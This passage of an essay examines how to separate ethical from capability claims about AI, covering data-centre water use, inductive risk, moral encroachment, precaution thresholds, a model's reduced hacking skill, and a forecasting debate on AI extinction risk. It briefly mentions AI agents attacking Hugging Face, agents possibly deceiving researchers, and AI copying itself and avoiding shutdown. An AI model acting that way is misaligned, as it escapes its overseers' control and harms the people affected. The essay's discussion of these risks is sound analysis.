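| It is unfair to make residents bear that cost | Ethical | No longer applies | Unchanged |
| What AI produces isn't worth the water | Capability and ethical | No longer applies | Weaker |
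| AI won't escape human control | Denial of a risk claim | Unchanged | Weaker |

The claims about water use and shortages aren't capability claims, because a data centre needs cooling whether the model it runs is good or useless. The claim about unfairness is strictly ethical, because a company that emptied a town's reservoir would owe the town something however good its chatbot was.

Whether AI is worth the water it uses depends partly on what it can do and partly on how much people value the results. A resident who thinks a chatbot's output is too poor to justify the water might still object if it wrote excellent poems or found new drugs, but would need a different reason.

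A data centre's water use has no bearing on whether AI will escape. If a resident who believes AI won't escape would take the danger more seriously once the company had installed a different cooling system, then dislike of the data centre was probably sustaining that belief.

The table is based on a data centre that stays the same size, but more capable AI could use more water by attracting more customers. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and will use about 649 in 2030. Someone who objects mainly to this growth should say so, because a limit on building, rather than a more capable model, would answer that objection.

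### What the figures on water show

There is little official information about how much water data centres use. In *Analyst Notes* (2026), Trygve M. of USAFacts, which collects American government statistics, answers "Not much!" to a question about how much data exists.

Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, collected figures for 65 data centres, mostly from company reports. The facilities took in between 270 gallons and 3.9 million gallons a day. The median was 121,000 gallons, 6.7 times what a large American office building used in 2012.

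About three quarters of the water a typical data centre takes in evaporates or is otherwise lost to the area, compared with about 12% for American public water supplies as a whole. Data centres also need most of their water on the hottest days, when daily use can be 3 to 30 times the average.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, argue that these peaks are a bigger problem than the annual total. They project that by 2030 data centres could take 0.6–1.1% of the water that American public systems supply each year. But there is no "national reservoir", and a town has to build pipes and treatment plants for its day of highest demand. In Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water" when one company asked for 6 million gallons a day.

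The resident's worry about shortages could therefore be right even though data centres use a small share of the country's water. To check, the town needs to compare the proposed data centre's peak demand with the spare capacity of its own water system on a hot day.

Figures for a single use of AI don't settle the question either. Google estimates that a typical text request to its Gemini model consumes 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports that some experts disagree with the findings. Even if the estimate is right, a typical data centre in Cooley and Shimabuku's collection consumes enough water in a day for about 1.3 billion requests. A person can therefore stop feeling guilty about using a chatbot and still oppose a nearby data centre.

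Critics and companies have both used bad numbers. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a proposed Google data centre in Chile could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Hao (2025) later corrected this because a government document had given residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger. According to Undark (2025), Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation, had pointed out the error. The corrected comparison still suggests that the data centre could use about as much water as everyone in the town.

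Industry representatives, citing a 2024 study from Virginia, have said that most data centres use no more water than a large office building. But 91% of the facilities in Cooley and Shimabuku's collection used more than the average large office.

Companies can fix much of the problem. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours new technology, describes cooling systems that use little or no water. But Han and colleagues warn that dry cooling needs more electricity, and many power plants use water too. According to Cooley and Shimabuku, data centres' indirect water use, much of it at power plants, is already 2.4 to 12 times their direct use. A company could therefore reduce demand on the town's reservoir but increase demand on a river elsewhere.

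ITIF (2026) also calls water "a convenient hook" for more general opposition to data centres and AI. That may be true of some campaigners. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that local campaigns, often citing water, stopped 20 projects worth $41 billion in the first three months of 2026. But campaigners' motives aren't evidence of whether a town will run short of water in August.

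None of this evidence bears on whether AI could escape human control. The resident would have to judge that from what AI agents have done, including the attack on Hugging Face.

### Where values belong

Factual and ethical claims can be kept separate even though values play a part in science, such as in choosing what to measure. A water company planning its pipes cares most about how much water a data centre takes in on the hottest day, while a farmer downstream cares how much never returns to the river. Their priorities can determine which quantity they measure, but the result doesn't depend on those priorities.

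Values also affect how much evidence to demand. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in a 1953 paper, "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments", that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. Scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

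*Inductive risk* is the possibility of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. In a 1956 reply to Richard Rudner, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they could report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to report one probability instead of another.

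Heather Douglas revived the idea in a 2000 paper, "Inductive Risk and Values in Science". One of her examples was a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting every borderline slide as cancer would produce more false alarms, and counting none would miss more real tumours, so the choice depends partly on which mistake is worse. Researchers who read AI agents' messages face a similar choice when they can't tell whether an agent was being deceptive or merely careless.

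In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas distinguished two roles for values. In a *direct* role, a value is itself a reason for a choice. Values can properly play this role when scientists choose what to study or refuse to do a cruel experiment. In an *indirect* role, a value helps scientists decide how much evidence is enough. Douglas argued that values should play only an indirect role when scientists judge what the evidence shows.

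Suppose an illustrator says that an AI company has treated artists badly. If she therefore wants strong evidence before a school relies on the company's software, her values play an indirect role. If she concludes that the software can't work, her values play a direct role where they don't belong.

People can also disguise a direct role as an indirect one by asking for more evidence each time they get what they asked for. The illustrator can guard against this by saying in advance what results would satisfy her.

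### How likely a danger has to be

A simple calculation shows how values can affect a decision without changing the probability of harm. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. The precaution is worth its cost, on average, if

p × L > C, or p > C/L

Suppose delaying a model for a safety test would cost a company $100 million (C), and the test might prevent a cyberattack that would cost $20 billion (L). The threshold is C/L, or 0.5%. If the chance of the attack is 1%, the test prevents an expected loss of $200 million and is worth doing. If the chance is 0.3%, the test prevents an expected loss of only $60 million and isn't worth doing.

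Values help to determine L, and therefore the threshold. Someone who cares more about the hospital patients an attack would endanger might set L at 2,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.05% but doesn't make an attack more likely. That person and the company could agree that the chance of an attack is 0.1% and still disagree about the test, without either making a factual mistake.

A sceptic who says only that a catastrophe is unlikely hasn't yet given a reason to reject the precaution, because 1% is unlikely and still twice the 0.5% threshold at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. The sceptic needs to say how unlikely the catastrophe is, or argue that the precaution costs more or achieves less than its supporters think. For example, if a test would catch only half of the dangerous models, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1%.

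If AI is worthless, society loses very little by delaying it, so C in the calculation is close to zero and even a tiny chance of disaster would justify the delay. People who think AI is worthless therefore have less practical reason than anyone else to insist that the danger is unreal.

Supporters of precaution can misuse the calculation too. If L is large enough, almost any precaution seems worthwhile, however weak the evidence of danger. But some precautions cause harm themselves, for instance by delaying a useful medicine, and those harms belong in C. People also have to compare each precaution with whatever else the money could buy.

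### Moral encroachment

According to *moral encroachment*, moral stakes can help determine whether somebody is justified in believing something, even if the evidence stays the same. Rima Basu, Renée Jorgensen Bolinger and Sarah Moss have defended different versions of this view.

In one standard example, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club in 1995 when a woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was black, and so were most of the attendants, so she had some statistical reason for her guess. Basu argues that a person can wrong someone by holding a belief like this, as well as by acting on it.

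Bolinger is more concerned with what people take for granted about others when deciding how to treat them. If everyone relied on such statistics, people like Franklin would suffer the same insult repeatedly. Moss argues that someone in the woman's position should keep in mind that the person in front of her may be an exception. Moss also applies moral encroachment to beliefs about probabilities, so on her view even "he is probably an attendant" could be unjustified.

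In debates about AI, moral encroachment could support a higher standard of proof for some beliefs. People might need better evidence before believing that Jacob Coxon lied about AI for money, because they would wrong him if he was sincere. They might also need better evidence before believing a model is safe, because other people could die if that belief is wrong.

Moral encroachment doesn't justify concluding that a model is weak because its makers treated artists badly. On the usual versions of the view, high stakes are a reason to withhold judgment, and someone who withholds judgment about whether AI is dangerous can't also be sure that it is harmless. An illustrator might say that believing a machine can do her job demeans her. At most, this would justify others in being slow to believe it. They would still have to take account of a fair test in which clients couldn't tell the machine's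 pictures from hers.

Critics of moral encroachment think the woman went wrong in how she treated Franklin, and that inductive risk already explains why people should be careful when acting on a guess. They disagree with its defenders about what justifies a belief, but neither side treats disapproval of a company as evidence about its software.

### When ethics and ability really are linked

Fixing an ethical fault sometimes changes what a system can do. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to make it an open model, which anyone can download. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so a critic could reasonably call it wrong to release an open model that is good at hacking. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse.

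According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured the effect by giving the model the source code of software with recently disclosed flaws, along with a short hint, and checking whether it could use the flaw to take control. A version trained without the cuts succeeded in 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version in 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still usually succeeds. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

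Maier points out that nobody had set out to train the model to hack. The skill came partly from security material in the general training data, and it grew as Moonshot trained the model further. The cuts had only a modest effect, which suggests that much of the skill comes with being good at programming. Moonshot ran the test itself, and its stated aim was only to keep open models from advancing the limits of AI hacking.

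Someone who changes their estimate of Kimi's hacking ability after hearing about the cuts is responding to evidence. Anyone applying the counterfactual test therefore also needs to ask how the repair would change the system. A new cooling system changes only the building's use of water and electricity, but removing data changes what a model learns, and restricting a model to openly licensed text can make it somewhat worse.

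Greater capability can also weaken some ethical objections and strengthen others. If a police camera often misidentifies people, the main complaint is that officers will arrest the wrong ones. If the camera becomes almost perfect, that complaint fades, but the government can now follow everyone wherever they go. The objection that AI will put illustrators out of work also grows stronger as the pictures improve. The objections about surveillance and lost work depend on AI being capable, so critics who make them have no motive to believe that it is weak.

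### Whether sorting claims helps the industry

Some critics distrust any attempt to discuss AI's merits separately from its harms. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, object to what they call an "untenable middle ground", where people admit AI does harm but defend responsible uses of it. They say this position involves "carrying water" for the companies pushing AI into every part of life.

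Bender and Muldowney also describe how people defend the position. Some answer worries about data centres by asking whether the critic flies or eats meat. Others point to scientific discoveries in fields they don't know well and ask how anyone could oppose the technology behind them. Bender and Muldowney reply that news reports often obscure which technology the scientists used, and that calling all of it "AI" gives chatbots credit for what very different technology did.

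They have a point about public debate. A company would much rather discuss what its model can do than where it got the training data, and audiences have limited patience. A critic who keeps conceding that the model is impressive may end up helping to sell it. But a critic can distinguish ethical claims from capability claims without giving both equal time. For example, the resident at the public meeting can accept that AI is capable and spend the whole speech on the reservoir.

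Bender and Muldowney want people to stop treating everything sold as AI as one thing. Software that turns scanned pages into text is useful, for example, but they argue that this doesn't justify using a chatbot for journalism. They suggest that journalists ask three questions, which can only be answered by keeping capability and ethics apart: what AI tools can do that existing methods can't, whether the result outweighs the ethical problems, and what evidence shows that the tools work as advertised.

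Sceptics often fairly complain that scientific discoveries credited to AI came from technology unrelated to chatbots, but this isn't true in every case. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of Claude, which the public also uses as a chatbot. A critic could still hold the ethical objection that Anthropic should never have built Claude, but couldn't attribute the proof to an unrelated technology.

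Critics who make their moral case depend on AI being weak take a risk, because the next model may be better. If they have told people to reject AI because it can't write working software, all of their objections will seem to have been answered once a model can.

A critic who separates ethical claims from capability claims can still alienate people. The Skeptic's *Evaluating the ethics of AI requires seeing through the never-ending hype* complains that people treat even banal remarks about AI's progress as a full defence of AI, and dismiss reasoned criticism as virtue signalling.

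The programmer and ecologist Alice Cecile had the same experience. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026) calls AI "an unfolding disaster" that threatens billions of workers, makes surveillance more accurate, exploits artists and emits too much carbon. Cecile also believes that AI is powerful and that boycotts won't stop it. Strangers who heard these arguments have assumed that Cecile was "a booster, a shill, a fascist, a fool".

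Cecile doesn't accept every charge against AI. In a footnote, Cecile calls claims about the effects of data centres' heat and low-frequency noise "effectively pseudoscience", and describes their water use as fixable and minor compared with that of other industries. This is reasonable for the country as a whole but too dismissive of places like Newton County. In the same footnote, Cecile places fears of extinction "somewhere between worrying and delusional". So a person can think AI is wrong and powerful and still doubt it will kill everyone.

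### Finding the facts behind a disagreement

The counterfactual test shows what one person's objection depends on. When two groups disagree, an *adversarial collaboration* can help them find the facts that would settle the matter. Opponents work together, learn to state each other's views fairly, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute organised an eight-week debate on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the debate, which involved 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. All 22 participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They debated online and on video calls, and suggested *cruxes*,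 questions whose answers would change their estimates.

The two groups' estimates changed very little. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall was unrelated to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously.

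Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. They also mostly agreed that AI would become capable. The sceptics thought it 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work, and the concerned group put it at 88%. They disagreed more about how soon AI would far surpass people, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

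One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how such a crux could affect a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. The sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that the event will happen. If it does, the estimate will rise to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 0.41%:

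0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The average of the sceptic's possible future risk estimates, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the present estimate. If it were higher, the sceptic would already expect to become more worried and should raise the estimate now.

The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect their estimate to change. Somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that estimate above 1%. A sceptic whose estimate hardly changes from year to year may therefore still be open to evidence.

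Rosenberg and colleagues expected the METR question to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Much of the rest seemed to come from broader assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theory. The concerned group gave more weight to how often more intelligent species, such as humans, had driven others to extinction. Participants in both groups also said they would change their estimates substantially if their peers did.

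The project was small, and its funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended many of the concerned participants. It also recruited people for their opinions about AI's risks, not about whether AI is morally wrong. To test whether the method works when moral disapproval is involved, researchers would have to recruit people who want AI banned on principle.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later returned to the limits of the method in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked participants in such projects whether taking part had been worth it. The institute's larger expert panel now makes regular forecasts about AI, but it doesn't pair opponents in the same way.

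The sceptics in the 2023 project said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory. It would be worth asking them again after the attack on Hugging Face.

Sceptics may not need to become much more worried to support precautions. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, compared with 32% in the concerned group. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such an event should lead to the same policy. A precaution that costs $1 and prevents a loss of $200 is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 0.5%, and both groups' median estimates exceed that threshold.
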